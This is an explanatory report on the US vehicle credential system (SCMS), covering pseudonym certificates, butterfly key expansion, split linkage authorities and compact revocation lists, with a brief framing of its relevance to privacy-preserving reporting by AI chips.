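# Misbehavior Authorities and Split Linkage in the US Vehicle Credential System, and What They Teach About Unmasking AI Chips

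## What is the vehicle credential system, and what problem does it solve?

The Security Credential Management System (SCMS) is the US design for issuing digital certificates to cars and shutting out cars that broadcast bad data. Cars use the certificates to sign the safety messages they broadcast to each other. This messaging is called vehicle-to-vehicle communication (V2V), or vehicle-to-everything (V2X) when traffic lights, roadside units and pedestrians also take part. A research consortium of carmakers developed the SCMS with the US Department of Transportation (USDOT) and had a first version in 2011.

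In V2V, every equipped car broadcasts a basic safety message up to ten times a second. The message gives the time and the car's position, speed, heading, brake status and recent path, and other equipped cars can receive it from 300 meters away or more. Software in the receiving car warns the driver if a collision is likely. Radio signals travel around corners and past other vehicles, so the warning can come before a camera or radar could detect the danger, such as when a driver turns left at an intersection with a blocked view. When USDOT announced its plan to require the technology, it cited an estimate that V2V and messages from roadside equipment could together prevent or reduce the severity of up to 80 percent of crashes that don't involve an impaired driver.

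V2V works only if receivers can trust the messages, but anyone with a suitable transmitter can send one. *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht, Therriault and colleagues, 2018), the main published account of the design, describes an unpublished assessment of the risks from forged messages. The assessment found no direct danger to life, because the applications then planned would only alert the driver and would never brake or steer. It did find a danger that drivers who got too many false warnings would switch the system off, and V2V needs most cars to take part. The finding of no direct danger to life holds only while cars do not act on the messages by themselves.

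### Signatures, certificates and revocation

A digital signature relies on a pair of mathematically related numbers, a private key that the sender keeps secret and a public key that the sender gives out freely. Working out the private key from the public one is not feasible. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the part of USDOT that regulates vehicle safety, described how a car would use these keys in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; V2V Communications* (2017), the proposed rule that would have required V2V in new light vehicles. The sending unit computes a hash of the message and its timestamp. The hash is a fixed-length digest that changes if anyone alters the input. A standard algorithm combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature. The receiving unit computes the hash again and uses the public key to check the signature against it. If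 the check succeeds, the holder of the private key signed exactly this message.

The receiver also needs a way to check that the key holder is a car at all, and certificates provide one. A certificate is a short statement, signed by a certificate authority (CA), that the holder of a given public key may send a given kind of message until a given date. The receiver does not need to know the sender, only to trust the CA. A higher authority signs the CA's own certificate, and so on up to a root authority whose certificate every unit holds from the start.

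Websites use certificates to establish who owns the site, but on the road the sender's role matters more than its identity. USDOT's *Introduction to Security Credential Management System (SCMS) Part 1 of 2*, a training course for people who deploy these systems, gives the example of a police car that requests a green light. The signal needs proof that the sender is a police car, but not which one. Vehicles can be anonymous because a certificate can show what a sender is permitted to do without identifying it.

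A car can also start sending false messages while its certificate is still valid. If a sensor fails or the owner tampers with the unit, for example, the car may report that it is braking while it speeds up. Since nobody can take the certificate back from the car, the system publishes a certificate revocation list (CRL), a signed list of what to reject, and receivers ignore any message whose certificate matches an entry.

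### Why one certificate per car is not enough

The simplest arrangement NHTSA considered was to give each car one certificate, valid for years. Receivers could have told genuine senders from impostors, but every message a car sent would have carried the same identifier. Anyone with radio receivers along the road could have sorted the recorded messages by certificate and seen where each car had been. Linking one of those location histories to a name would take a single match with outside information, such as a crash report. As Brecht and colleagues point out, most private cars have one registered owner, so tracking the car more or less means tracking a person.

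Leaving personal details out of the messages does not solve this, because a certificate that never changes still identifies the car. NHTSA proposed to exclude the vehicle identification number, owner data and anything else that someone could reasonably link to an individual. It even worried that stating a car's length and width too exactly would help to single it out.

The SCMS therefore gives each car a large supply of pseudonym certificates, which contain no real-world identifier, and the car switches between them, typically every five minutes. The car's stable identity is its long-term credential, the enrollment certificate, which it shows only to the SCMS when requesting pseudonym certificates and never broadcasts.

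The system's privacy goal is modest. USDOT's training course describes it as making sure that V2X is never the cheapest way to track someone, since license plates, toll tags, cellphones and the radio sensors in tires already make tracking possible. Brecht and colleagues likewise treat unlinkability as a matter of degree. The further apart two transmissions are in time and space, the harder it should be to tell that they came from the same car. The design aims to defeat tracking by someone who places receivers at two distant spots and compares certificates, which is cheaper than recording every message a car sends. Someone who does record every message can follow the car regardless of certificates, because each reported position leads to the next. The design also doesn't try to prevent someone from recognizing a radio by quirks in its signal.

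### Outside and inside attackers

Changing certificates protects against what Brecht and colleagues call an outside attacker, who has only the broadcasts. It does not protect against an inside attacker, who also has records from the issuing process. An ordinary CA that gave one car a thousand certificates would have a file linking them, and an employee or hacker with that file could reconstruct the car's path from recorded messages.

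The SCMS splits the issuing process among several offices, run by separate organizations, so that at least two of them must collude to gain meaningful information for tracking a car. For example, the registration authority knows which car asked for certificates but cannot read the certificates it passes back, while the pseudonym certificate authority makes the certificates without knowing who receives them. The design forbids one organization from running both, because it would then know which certificates belonged to which car. *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (Yoshizawa, Singelée and colleagues, 2022), written from outside the project, interprets the design the same way and adds that the separation goes further than the European standard requires.

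This protects drivers against one curious, careless or hacked office, but not against two that cooperate. That is partly deliberate, since the offices have to be able to act together against a car that misbehaves. In everyday use, "identifying" a car can mean any of three things. Linking means telling that two messages share a sender, excluding means shutting that sender out, and naming means learning who the sender is. An ordinary certificate authority with complete records could do all three alone.

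### The offices

Brecht and colleagues list more than a dozen components. The following are the ones involved during an ordinary car's lifetime, roughly in the order the car encounters them.

- The SCMS Manager sets policy for the whole system, including the guidelines for reviewing revocations.
- Certification services specify how a type of device qualifies for certificates and which types have done so.
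- The device configuration manager vouches that a particular new device is eligible and supplies its initial settings.
- The enrollment certificate authority issues the long-term enrollment certificate.
- The location obscurer proxy replaces a device's network address with its own, so that the offices behind it cannot infer where the device is.
- The registration authority (RA) checks the enrollment certificate, splits the car's request into requests for single certificates, shuffles them with those of other cars, and later hands the results back.
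- Two linkage authorities (LAs) each supply half of a hidden value that ties one car's certificates together.
- The pseudonym certificate authority (PCA), which newer standards call the authorization certificate authority (ACA), signs the pseudonym certificates.
- The misbehavior authority (MA) receives reports of bad messages, investigates them, decides on revocation and signs the revocation list.
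- The CRL store and the CRL broadcast component distribute that list.

Other parts of the system maintain the chain of trust. The root certificate authority is at the top, and an intermediate authority shields it from everyday traffic and attacks. If a root fails, a group of electors can vote to remove it or add another. A policy generator signs the configuration files that all the other components use.

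### Twenty certificates a week

The first answer to how many certificates a car should hold, and how long each should last, came from the Safety Pilot Model Deployment, a field trial of 2,836 vehicles in Ann Arbor, Michigan, that ran from August 2012 to February 2014. Each certificate was valid for one particular five-minute slot, so each car needed 105,120 certificates a year. The trial was issuing almost 300 million a year, according to *V2V Communication Security* (Weimerskirch, 2014), a talk by one of the designers.

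This scheme protected privacy well, but slots expired whether or not the car was moving. With an average daily commute of under an hour, more than 95 percent of the certificates would have gone unused. The designers also assumed that in the early years many cars would reach the internet only for a few seconds at a time, when they passed a roadside unit at an intersection or a gas station. A car might therefore have to carry three years' supply, or more than 300,000 certificates. At the 117 bytes NHTSA expected per certificate, that comes to about 37 megabytes, which is very little for a phone but which Brecht and colleagues judged prohibitively expensive in automotive-grade memory.

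Making certificates last longer reduces the number needed, but a car with a single certificate for the week would be trackable all week. The remaining option is to let several certificates be valid at the same time and have the car rotate among them. When only one certificate is valid at a time, a car can only appear as one car. But someone who breaks into a unit with twenty valid certificates can use them all at once to fake a traffic jam on an empty road, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. A larger weekly set therefore gives drivers more privacy but also lets an attacker fake more cars.

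The designers chose a minimum of 20 certificates for each week, all valid for that whole week, with one to three years' worth loaded in advance. They adapted the model from the CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium, a European industry group. At 20 a week, a vehicle needs 1,040 certificates a year, about a hundredth of the trial's figure, or 3,120 for three years. Brecht and colleagues present 20 as a balance among conflicting requirements, without deriving it from a measured level of privacy, and leave the SCMS Manager free to refine it. European proposals surveyed by Yoshizawa and colleagues range from 10 to 100.

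Certificates repeat within the week, which weakens privacy. A car that changes certificates every five minutes gets through its set in 100 minutes of driving. Someone who drives an hour a day would use each certificate about four times a week, and an observer with receivers along the route could link Monday's trip to Wednesday's. NHTSA therefore overstated the protection when it tentatively concluded that an observer could link no more than five minutes of messages at a time. Brecht and colleagues say more carefully that a car reusing certificates is linkable only within the week. NHTSA asked for comments on whether cars should vary the order of rotation, which would make repeats harder to predict but would not remove them. When the week ends, the car discards the whole set, and the new one has no visible connection to the old.

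Loading years of certificates in advance also makes revocation hard. If cars came back for new certificates every day, the system could refuse new certificates to a misbehaving car and would need no revocation list. But Weimerskirch noted that a car with a month's supply can misbehave for a month. Listing each of a car's certificates separately would make the list unmanageable, so every pseudonym certificate carries a linkage value, a number that lets a single entry on the list cover all of that car's certificates.

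### Scale and origin

At full size, the SCMS would serve 300 million vehicles and issue about 300 billion certificates a year. Brecht and colleagues believed that the largest existing certificate system, used for Europay, Mastercard and Visa payment cards, issued single-digit billions a year. The largest government-run system, used for US defense identity cards, issued fewer than 10 million.

The Crash Avoidance Metrics Partnership (CAMP), an industry consortium, designed the system under cooperative agreements with USDOT. Weimerskirch credits Ford, GM, Honda, Hyundai-Kia, Mercedes-Benz, Nissan and Volkswagen/Audi with supporting the project. The 2011 version ran in the Ann Arbor trial, and the team then reworked it into the system of 20 certificates a week that Brecht and colleagues describe. That system was a leading candidate when NHTSA proposed its V2V mandate in January 2017. NHTSA withdrew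 the proposal in the Federal Register in November 2023 (*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; V2V Communications*, 2023). Several commercial providers nevertheless now issue certificates for actual deployments, according to USDOT's 2024 fact sheet *Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Security*.

A similar conflict arises with the specialized chips that train and run large AI systems. Some people who work on AI governance want these chips to send signed reports about their configuration or activity, so that an outside party could check whether the owners keep to agreed limits. The owners, however, may not want every report to be traceable to a particular machine. The SCMS interests people working on AI governance because its devices report under pseudonyms by default, and separate organizations must cooperate to single out a device.

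## How does a car get certificates that no single office can trace to it?

The SCMS divides the issuing of certificates among several offices and disguises the car's keys as they pass from one office to the next. Brecht and colleagues describe the procedure, and CAMP's *Security Credential Management System Proof-of-Concept Implementation* (2016) specifies it message by message for the working version that CAMP built for USDOT's pilot sites. Deployments still mostly follow that version's parameters, according to *Pseudonym Scheme Based on Hybrid Certificates for Security Credential Management System* (2026), which proposes a successor.

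### Enrollment

A new device first goes through bootstrapping, a one-time setup in a secure environment. It receives the certificates of the electors, the root authorities, the MA and the policy generator, which it needs to check what other parties send it later. It then gets its own enrollment certificate, along with the RA's certificate and network address. The device configuration manager passes all of this to the device.

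The newer standard for managing these certificates, IEEE 1609.2.1, lets the device do more of this itself. According to *Performance Analysis of Security Certificate Management System in Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X)* (2023), the enrollment authority has the device's public key on file before the device leaves the factory. When the device first starts up, it signs its enrollment request with the matching private key.

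A device with two enrollment certificates could collect two sets of pseudonym certificates and pose as twice as many cars. CAMP's rules therefore allow only one enrollment certificate per device for each set of message permissions. The enrollment authority has no technical way to check this, so the rule depends on audits of the device configuration manager.

### The request and the proxy

The car asks for pseudonym certificates only once. Its request contains the enrollment certificate, the current time, the desired start date and some key material from which the SCMS can derive all the public keys the car will ever need. The default request covers three years, or 3,120 certificates. The car signs the request with its enrollment key and encrypts it so that only the RA can read it.

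The request travels through the location obscurer proxy, which replaces the car's network address with its own, as a home router does for the computers behind it. Without the proxy, the RA's logs would record the places where a car picked up its certificates from roadside units. The proxy receives the car's address but cannot read the request.

The RA then checks the signature, confirms that an approved authority issued the enrollment certificate, and looks for the device on its internal blacklist. It also checks that the car has not already placed an order, and that the signed time is within five seconds of its own clock, so that nobody can replay a recorded request. If any check fails, the car gets only a generic server error, and the RA records the real reason in its log so that an attacker probing the system can't learn it. A car that passes gets a download address and a time to come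 back.

### One request, thousands of keys

Each certificate needs its own key pair, and the private key should never exist outside the car. CAMP's reason is that if another party generated the keys, the owner of a misbehaving car could claim that this party had sent the messages.

If the car generated everything itself, it would have to make 3,120 key pairs for signing and another 3,120 for receiving its certificates in encrypted form. It would then have to upload about 200 kilobytes of public keys, which is a lot for a car that may be online for only a few seconds at an intersection. A technique called butterfly key expansion shrinks the upload to less than one kilobyte.

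The technique uses elliptic curve cryptography, in which public keys are points on a curve and any two points can be added to get another. A private key is a number a, and its public key is the point aG, found by adding a copies of a shared base point G. Computing aG from a is easy, but for the curves in use nobody knows a practical way to recover a from aG on an ordinary computer. Recovering a is called the elliptic curve discrete logarithm problem. The multiples of G repeat after a fixed number of additions, l, so calculations with private keys keep only the remainder after division by l.

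Butterfly keys exploit the fact that aG + bG = (a + b)G. Someone who has the public key aG, but not a, can still add bG to it. The result is a valid public key whose private key, a + b, only the holder of a can work out. The procedure has four steps:

1. The car picks a random secret a and computes the seed key A = aG, called the caterpillar key. It also picks a random key k for AES, a standard encryption algorithm. It sends A and k to the RA and keeps a to itself.
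2. For certificate j of week i, the RA computes a number f_k(i, j) and from it the cocoon key B = A + f_k(i, j)G. It sends B to the PCA.
3. The PCA picks a new random number c and puts the butterfly key, B + cG, in the certificate. It sends c back with the certificate.
4. The car computes the private key a + f_k(i, j) + c.

The expansion function f_k has to produce numbers that look random to anyone without k. Its input is a 128-bit block made of 32 zero bits, the week number, the certificate number and 32 more zero bits. The RA makes three versions of this block by adding 1, 2 or 3 to it, encrypts each version under k, and combines each result with its own input by exclusive-or. It then joins the three results into one 384-bit number and takes the remainder after division by l. Since l has only 256 bits, the remainder is very close to evenly distributed.

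### An example with small numbers

The curve y² = x³ + 2x + 2 modulo 17 is small enough to work through by hand. The point G = (5, 1) on this curve has order l = 19. Suppose a car picks a = 8 and the expansion function gives 5 for one certificate and 13 for another.

| | Certificate 1 | Certificate 2 | Who has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car's secret a | 8 | 8 | Car |
| Seed key A = 8G | (13, 7) | (13, 7) | Car, RA |
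| f_k(i, j) | 5 | 13 | Car, RA |
| Cocoon key B | 13G = (16, 4) | 2G = (6, 3) | Car, RA, PCA |
| PCA's random c | 15 | 10 | PCA, car |
| Certificate key B + cG | 9G = (7, 6) | 12G = (0, 11) | PCA, car, and anyone who receives the car's messages |
| Private key | 9 | 12 | Car |

The RA gets the first cocoon key by adding 5G, which is (9, 16), to (13, 7), without needing to know that a is 8. In the second column, 8 + 13 is 21, which leaves 2 after division by 19. On a curve with 19 points, anyone could find the secrets by trying them all, but the curve in the SCMS has about 2^256 points.

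The RA cannot sign messages as the car, because it doesn't have a. It also can't recognize the car's certificates on the road. Suppose it sent out the cocoon key (16, 4) and later receives a message signed under (7, 6). A c of 15 would connect the two, but a c of 18 would connect (16, 4) to (0, 11) equally well, and every other point on the curve can be reached with some value of c. More computing power would not help the RA, because the certificate key by itself contains no information about the cocoon key. This protection requires c to be truly random and secret. CAMP warns that if c were constant or predictable, the RA could match each certificate to its request and follow the car.

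The PCA knows c, but it cannot sign as the car either, because the private key 9 comes from 13 + 15 and only the car knows the 13. The PCA also can't tell that (16, 4) and (6, 3) came from the same car. Subtracting 5G from the first and 13G from the second gives (13, 7) both times, but the PCA would need k to find those two multipliers.

### Implicit certificates

These formulas apply directly to explicit certificates, which state the public key in full. The implemented SCMS gives cars implicit certificates, which use less storage and radio capacity. An implicit certificate replaces the public key and signature with one curve point, which receivers combine with the PCA's public key and a hash of the certificate to compute the car's public key. The PCA makes the point by adding a random cG to the cocoon key, and sends the car a number it needs to compute its private key. As with explicit certificates,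 the RA cannot match what goes into the PCA with what comes out. *All You Need to Know About V2X PKI Certificates*, from AutoCrypt, a company that sells SCMS services, states that the company's system supports both kinds of certificate.

### How strong is the evidence that this works?

Brecht and colleagues give a short informal proof that anyone who could work out a car's private key from its certificate keys could also solve the discrete logarithm problem. The proof shows that the private keys stay secret. It does not cover tracking or rule out forging a signature without the key.

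Boldyreva, Kumar and Sun (2024), in *Provable Security Analysis of Butterfly Key Mechanism Protocol in IEEE 1609.2.1 Standard*, published the first formal analysis of the butterfly key protocol, more than a decade after the first version of the SCMS. They proved that an attacker who controls one office can neither forge a car's signature nor tell whether two certificate keys belong to the same car, provided that the standard adopts some small changes. For example, the PCA should use a hash of c and the cocoon key instead of c itself, so that a dishonest PCA gains nothing by choosing c carefully. They know of no attack on the current protocol and need the changes only for the proof. If the RA and the PCA collude, the protocol provides no privacy. Kumar also helped design the SCMS, so the analysis is not fully independent, although others can check the proof.

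The method would not be secure against a large quantum computer, which could solve the discrete logarithm problem. An RA with such a machine could compute the car's decryption keys and read the certificates it passes on to the car. Brecht and colleagues acknowledge that butterfly keys would then need a redesign, and several groups have proposed one. Eaton, Lamontagne and Matsakis, in *Provably Secure Butterfly Key Expansion from the CRYSTALS Post-Quantum Schemes*, present the first version with a security proof, based on algorithms selected by the US standards institute NIST. *Multivariate Cryptography-Based Anonymous Certificate Scheme* (2026) keeps the separate disguises added by the RA and the PCA, but replaces the added curve points with random matrices. *Pseudonym Scheme Based on Hybrid Certificates for Security Credential Management System* hides each public key from the RA by encrypting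 it to the PCA.

### Splitting and shuffling

Even with disguised keys, if the RA passed on a car's 3,120 requests in a row, the PCA could link the certificates by noting which ones it had signed one after another. The RA therefore splits each order into requests for single certificates and shuffles them with requests from other cars. Each request contains an unsigned certificate, a key for encrypting the reply, and two encrypted half-values, one from each linkage authority. Only the PCA can read the half-values, which it combines into the linkage value.

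The proof of concept shuffles 10,000 requests or a day's worth, whichever comes first. Brecht and colleagues don't say how much privacy this provides. If each request is for a single certificate, as their description suggests, a batch holds one week's certificates for 500 cars, but full three-year orders for only about three. The PCA sees the week and number of each certificate, and a car has only one certificate for each combination of the two, so requests with the same week and number must come from different cars. For any other pair of requests, a guess that both came from the same car would be right about one time in three in a batch of three cars, and one time in 500 in a batch of 500.

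The time it takes to fill a batch depends on how many cars are joining. In a May 2016 release of the specification, CAMP planned for up to 17 million new vehicles in the first year. They would need about 53 billion certificates, and a single RA handling all of them would fill a batch of 10,000 every six seconds. In a small deployment, the mix could include only a few cars, or just one, by the end of the day. CAMP also allows the RA to relax the shuffling for a car's first order, because carmakers have little time to spare during production. The first order is the largest, so this exception weakens the shuffling for the most certificates. The operator can change the batch size, and a larger minimum would fix this but make the wait longer.

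The PCA can also learn which pair of linkage authorities served a request, because each authority encrypts its half-values with a secret key that it shares with the PCA. If an RA used several pairs, the PCA could sort that RA's requests into groups. CAMP considered a form of encryption that would hide the pair, but decided that it needed too much computation, and advised each RA to use as few pairs as possible, ideally one.

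A dishonest RA that worked with more than one PCA could get around the shuffle. Boldyreva and colleagues point out that it could send all of one car's requests to one PCA and all of another car's to a second, then tell the two cars apart on the road by which PCA had signed their certificates. They consider this unlikely in practice because they expect a carmaker to hire one SCMS provider, with one RA and one PCA.

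### Why the PCA encrypts each certificate and then signs it

The RA delivers the finished certificates and knows which car they are for. If it could read them, it could recognize that car on the road. The PCA therefore encrypts each certificate, together with c, so that only the car can decrypt it.

The encryption keys also come from butterfly expansion. The car includes a second seed key, H = hG, and a second AES key, e, in its original request. The RA uses them to compute a separate encryption key, H + f_e(i, j)G, for each certificate, and the car can decrypt with h + f_e(i, j). If the car supplied one encryption key for all its certificates, the PCA would see the same key on every request and know that the requests came from the same car.

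Encryption alone would not stop a dishonest RA from reading a car's certificates. The RA tells the PCA which encryption key to use, so it could substitute a key of its own, open the reply, copy the certificate, and encrypt it again with the car's real key without the car noticing. To prevent this, the PCA signs each reply after encrypting it. The RA can still open a reply encrypted to its own key, but it cannot forge the PCA's signature on the re-encrypted version. The car checks the signature before decrypting, and if the check fails, it discards the reply and reports the problem to the MA. The signature also prevents the RA from passing off certificates it made up as the PCA's. Finally, the car checks that the private key it computed matches the certificate.

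Encryption is much of the PCA's work, because encrypting each certificate takes two slow curve multiplications. Boldyreva and colleagues proved that the PCA can safely reuse one random number across many encryptions, which would cut this to about one multiplication per certificate.

### Delivery

The RA collects the encrypted replies for one car and packs each week's worth into a file. The car downloads the files through the proxy whenever it has a connection, and can resume if the connection drops. The connection to the RA is also encrypted, to guard against an attack that CAMP's specification calls "somewhat exotic". Someone could record a car's encrypted certificates during the download, extract the car's keys years later at a junkyard, and use them to trace its old trips in a large database of recorded messages.

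After that, the car doesn't have to request certificates again. The RA stores the seed keys for the car's whole life and keeps ordering new certificates until the car is on the internal blacklist or stops collecting them for a long time. Every car switches to its next weekly set at the same time, 4 a.m. Eastern Standard Time on Tuesday. CAMP chose the hour with the fewest fatal crashes, and each set overlaps with the next by an hour so that a car in an emergency can delay the switch.

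### What each office keeps

The offices keep records of each certificate in case they later have to revoke it. Brecht and colleagues list most of these records, and CAMP's specification adds the RA's copy of the seed keys.

| Office | What it stores | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| RA | The car's enrollment certificate, seed keys and AES keys; a hash of each request it sent to the PCA | The certificates and their linkage values |
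| PCA | The certificate and its linkage value; both encrypted half-values with their week and number; the hash of the RA's request | The enrollment certificate, and any record of which requests came from one car |
| Linkage authority 1 | The linkage seed for each car, and its own half-values | The other half-values, the certificates and the enrollment certificate |
| Linkage authority 2 | The linkage seed for each car, and its own half-values | The other half-values, the certificates and the enrollment certificate |

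No single office's records connect a certificate to a device. The RA knows the device but has never seen its certificates. The PCA has the certificates, but its records lead to a device only through the request hash, which only the RA can match to a car. A linkage authority knows which of its half-values belong to the same car, but not which car, and it can't find them in the certificates, which show only the combination of both halves. The request hash appears in both the RA's and the PCA's records because the offices need it to find the enrollment certificate of a misbehaving car.

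## How can one short entry revoke thousands of certificates without exposing the car's past?

The SCMS can revoke a car with a single entry of about 40 bytes on the revocation list, even if the car still holds a full three-year supply of certificates. The entry contains two secret numbers that any receiver can use to compute the linkage values in the car's current and future certificates. Nobody can use them to compute the values in the car's older certificates, so what it sent in earlier weeks stays private.

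### From a seed to a linkage value

Each of the two linkage authorities keeps its own secret for every car. Brecht and colleagues specify how an authority turns that secret into half-values:

1. The authority picks a random 128-bit number, the initial linkage seed ls(0).
2. For each week i, it computes a new seed from the one before: ls(i) = H(la_id ‖ ls(i−1)). Here la_id is the authority's 32-bit identifier, ‖ means writing one string after another, and H gives the first 16 bytes of the output of SHA-256, a standard hash function.
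3. For certificate j of that week, it encrypts la_id ‖ j with AES, using the week's seed as the key. It combines the result with the input by exclusive-or and keeps the first 9 bytes. This is the pre-linkage value, plv(i, j).

The linkage value in the certificate is the exclusive-or of the two authorities' halves: lv(i, j) = plv₁(i, j) ⊕ plv₂(i, j).

The hash derives each week's seed from the previous week's and works in one direction only. The encryption turns that seed into as many values as the week needs without revealing it. The PCA, which sees the half-values, can therefore work back to a seed only by guessing.

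A car's chain of seeds has no fixed end. When the RA orders more certificates, it needs half-values from the same chain, but it must not learn the seed. Each authority therefore encrypts the initial seed with its own public key and gives the RA the result as a label. The RA sends the label back whenever it needs more half-values, and only that authority can decrypt it.

### Why one half gives nothing away

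Exclusive-or compares two strings bit by bit and writes a 1 wherever they differ. Suppose that half-values were only 8 bits long, and that for one certificate the first authority produced 0x3A and the second 0x5C:

| | Hexadecimal | Binary |
|---|---|---|
| Half-value from authority 1 | 0x3A | 0011 1010 |
| Half-value from authority 2 | 0x5C | 0101 1100 |
| Linkage value in the certificate | 0x66 | 0110 0110 |

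Suppose someone at authority 1 receives a message whose certificate shows 0x66. The authority's records have 0x3A for this car and 0xC4 for another. The message came from this car if authority 2's half was 0x5C, and from the other if it was 0xA2, since 0xC4 ⊕ 0xA2 is also 0x66. For every half-value in the records, exactly one value from authority 2 would produce 0x66, so without authority 2's values, the person has no reason to suspect one car more than another.

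The real half-values are AES outputs, not truly random numbers, so this protection lasts only as long as AES is sound and the other authority keeps its seeds secret. Each authority must also supply a new half-value for every certificate. If authority 2 used the same half-value for all 20 certificates in a week, authority 1 could cancel it out by taking the exclusive-or of any two of their printed values. Authority 1 could then search its own half-values for a pair with the same exclusive-or.

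If a single authority supplied the whole of each linkage value, it could compute all of them for every car. The seeds for 300 million cars, at 16 bytes each, would take up less than 5 gigabytes, so anyone who copied one small disk could link the messages of every car in the country.

### What a published entry exposes

To revoke a car from week i onward, the MA publishes both of that week's seeds, ls₁(i) and ls₂(i), with the identifiers of the two authorities. A receiver then repeats the authorities' steps, encrypting with each seed to get the half-values and combining them to get all the linkage values the car can show that week. To get the next week's values, it hashes each seed once and does the same.

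To go back a week, a receiver would have to find a number that hashes to the published seed. The only known way is to try candidates, and there are 2^128 of them. A machine trying a trillion a second would need about 10^19 years.

Suppose that a car has a three-year supply and the MA revokes it in week 60:

| Weeks | Certificates | What anyone with the list can compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 59 | 1,180 | Nothing |
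| 60 | 20 | All 20 linkage values, including those of certificates the car has already used |
| 61 to 156 | 1,920 | All linkage values |

The car's past is therefore protected only up to the start of the current week. Khodaei and Papadimitratos (2020), in *Scalable & Resilient Vehicle-Centric Certificate Revocation List Distribution in Vehicular Communication Systems*, point out that a list released late in the week can be used to link messages the car has already signed that week. Since the week changes early on Tuesday, a revocation on Monday evening exposes almost seven days of driving, while one at noon on Tuesday exposes a few hours. If revocations are spread evenly over the week, the average exposure is half a week. Linking the messages requires recordings of them, which could have been made before anyone suspected the car.

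The exposure happens because all 20 certificates are valid for the whole week. If the list left out those the car had already used, the car could use them again until they expired on Tuesday. Khodaei and Papadimitratos avoid this problem in their design by giving each pseudonym a lifetime of minutes to hours and building a hash chain into the issuing process. When the system revokes a car, its expired pseudonyms stay unlinkable.

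The SCMS could also publish the seeds for the following week. That would keep the current week private, but the misbehaving car could go on sending messages that other cars accept until Tuesday. A US patent on linkage values, *Cryptographic methods and systems for managing digital certificates with linkage values* (2023), says revocation usually starts in the current week or in the week when the misbehavior was first detected. If an investigation took a month, starting from the week of detection would expose that whole month. Brecht and colleagues use the current week.

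From then on, the car has no privacy while it keeps transmitting. The list has to be public for receivers to use it, so anyone with a copy and some radios can recognize the car each time it passes until its preloaded certificates run out, which can take three years. The entry links the car's messages and excludes it without naming anyone, but a car's movements usually show where it is parked at night. An honest driver with a faulty sensor can avoid being tracked this way. The car's own certificates contain the listed values, so its software can find the car on the list and stop transmitting.

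### Revoking a car for one week

The designers provided no way to undo a revocation. Even if the MA removed the entry, other people would still have the seeds, so a repaired car has to repeat bootstrapping and get new certificates. This makes the list a poor tool for short-term needs. *Privacy-preserving certificate linkage/revocation in VANETs without Linkage Authorities* (Simplicio, Cominetti and colleagues, 2018) mentions vehicle theft and kidnapping as cases where temporarily suspending a car's privacy would help.

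A proposed mechanism, which the patent also describes, would let the Misbehavior Authority (MA) suspend a car for selected weeks. Each linkage authority hashes the week's seed once more to get a "linkage hook", and derives its half-values from that instead of from the seed. If the MA publishes a car's two hooks for week 60, receivers can compute that week's 20 linkage values. They can't recover the seeds from the hooks, so they learn nothing about any other week. A four-week suspension would take four pairs of hooks. Receivers must compute one more hash per seed each week.

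Besides suspension, the patent suggests using hooks to let cars and roadside units follow a hijacked car, or to let investigators establish which messages the vehicles in a crash sent. But hooks link everything a car sends in the week, however short the episode of interest. If they go on a public list, anyone can follow the hijacked car, not only the police.

### How long the list gets

For certificate types without linkage values, the SCMS lists each revoked certificate separately by an 8-byte shortened hash. Listing a three-year supply of pseudonym certificates this way would take 3,120 × 8 = 24,960 bytes. A pair of seeds (32 bytes) and the two authority identifiers (8 bytes in total) take only 40 bytes.

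| What the list contains | Per revoked car | 10,000 revoked cars |
|---|---|---|
| Every certificate for three years | 25 KB | 250 MB |
| Only the current week's 20 certificates | 160 bytes | 1.6 MB |
| Two seeds and two identifiers | 40 bytes | 400 KB |

Brecht and colleagues give the radio channel's capacity as 6 megabits a second. At that rate, sending 250 MB would occupy the whole channel for five and a half minutes, but a car passing a roadside unit has only a few seconds. The 400 KB list would take about half a second. If most cars use the same pair of authorities, the list can include the authorities' identifiers once for all those cars, which shrinks it to about 320 KB.

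If the list covered only the current week's certificates, every car would need a new one every week, though its size would be competitive at 1.6 MB. A car that has last month's list of seeds can compute this week's linkage values from it, so it will reject every car on that list even if it has been offline since.

The short entry reveals which revoked certificates belong to the same car. A list of the individual certificates in random order would not, but in practice the difference in privacy is small. With 10,000 revoked cars out of 300 million, only one car in 30,000 is on the list, so two revoked certificates that turn up in the same town probably come from the same car anyway.

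The designers assumed that every carmaker would provide storage for at least 10,000 entries. An entry has to stay on the list until the car's preloaded certificates expire, because the internal blacklist only stops the car from getting new ones. If every revoked car has a full three-year supply, about 64 revocations a week nationwide would fill the 10,000 entries. In the same paper, Brecht and colleagues assume only that fewer than 1 percent of cars are revoked. One percent of 250 million cars would be 2.5 million entries, or 100 MB, and a car with the minimum storage could keep one in 250 of them.

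They expected entries to have labels, such as a location or the severity of the misbehavior, so that a car with little memory could keep the ones that mattered most to it. The 2016 version of the standard they cite had no clear mechanism for this. A receiver that drops an entry accepts messages from the revoked car as if it had not been revoked.

### What a receiver has to compute

A receiver with 10,000 entries has to prepare a table of revoked linkage values for each week. For each entry it does the following:

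- It hashes both seeds forward, which takes two hashes.
- It computes 20 half-values from each seed, which takes 40 AES encryptions.
- It combines the halves into 20 linkage values.

Processing the whole list takes 20,000 hashes and 400,000 encryptions a week and produces 200,000 linkage values. At a million encryptions a second, a modest rate for a current processor, the encryption takes less than half a second. The car already has the seeds it needs, so it can do this work at any time before the week changes.

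At 9 bytes per entry, the table takes up 1.8 MB. *Network-efficient authenticated pseudonym-based V2X communications with constant revocation costs* (Trabucco, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) arrives at 3.6 MB because it assumes 40 certificates a week. A car also needs two tables during the hour when one weekly set overlaps with the next. The list is therefore four or five times as large in the receiver's memory as it is when broadcast.

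When a message arrives, the car checks for revocation by looking up one linkage value in the table. In a sorted table of 200,000 values, that takes at most 18 comparisons, far less work than checking the signature, so the length of the list hardly affects how quickly a car can react to a warning.

### Could two cars have the same linkage value?

A 9-byte value can take 2^72 forms, about 4.7 × 10^21. Two cars could still get the same value in the same week by chance, and if one were revoked, receivers would also reject the other. Values from different weeks can't be confused, because receivers check the week together with the value.

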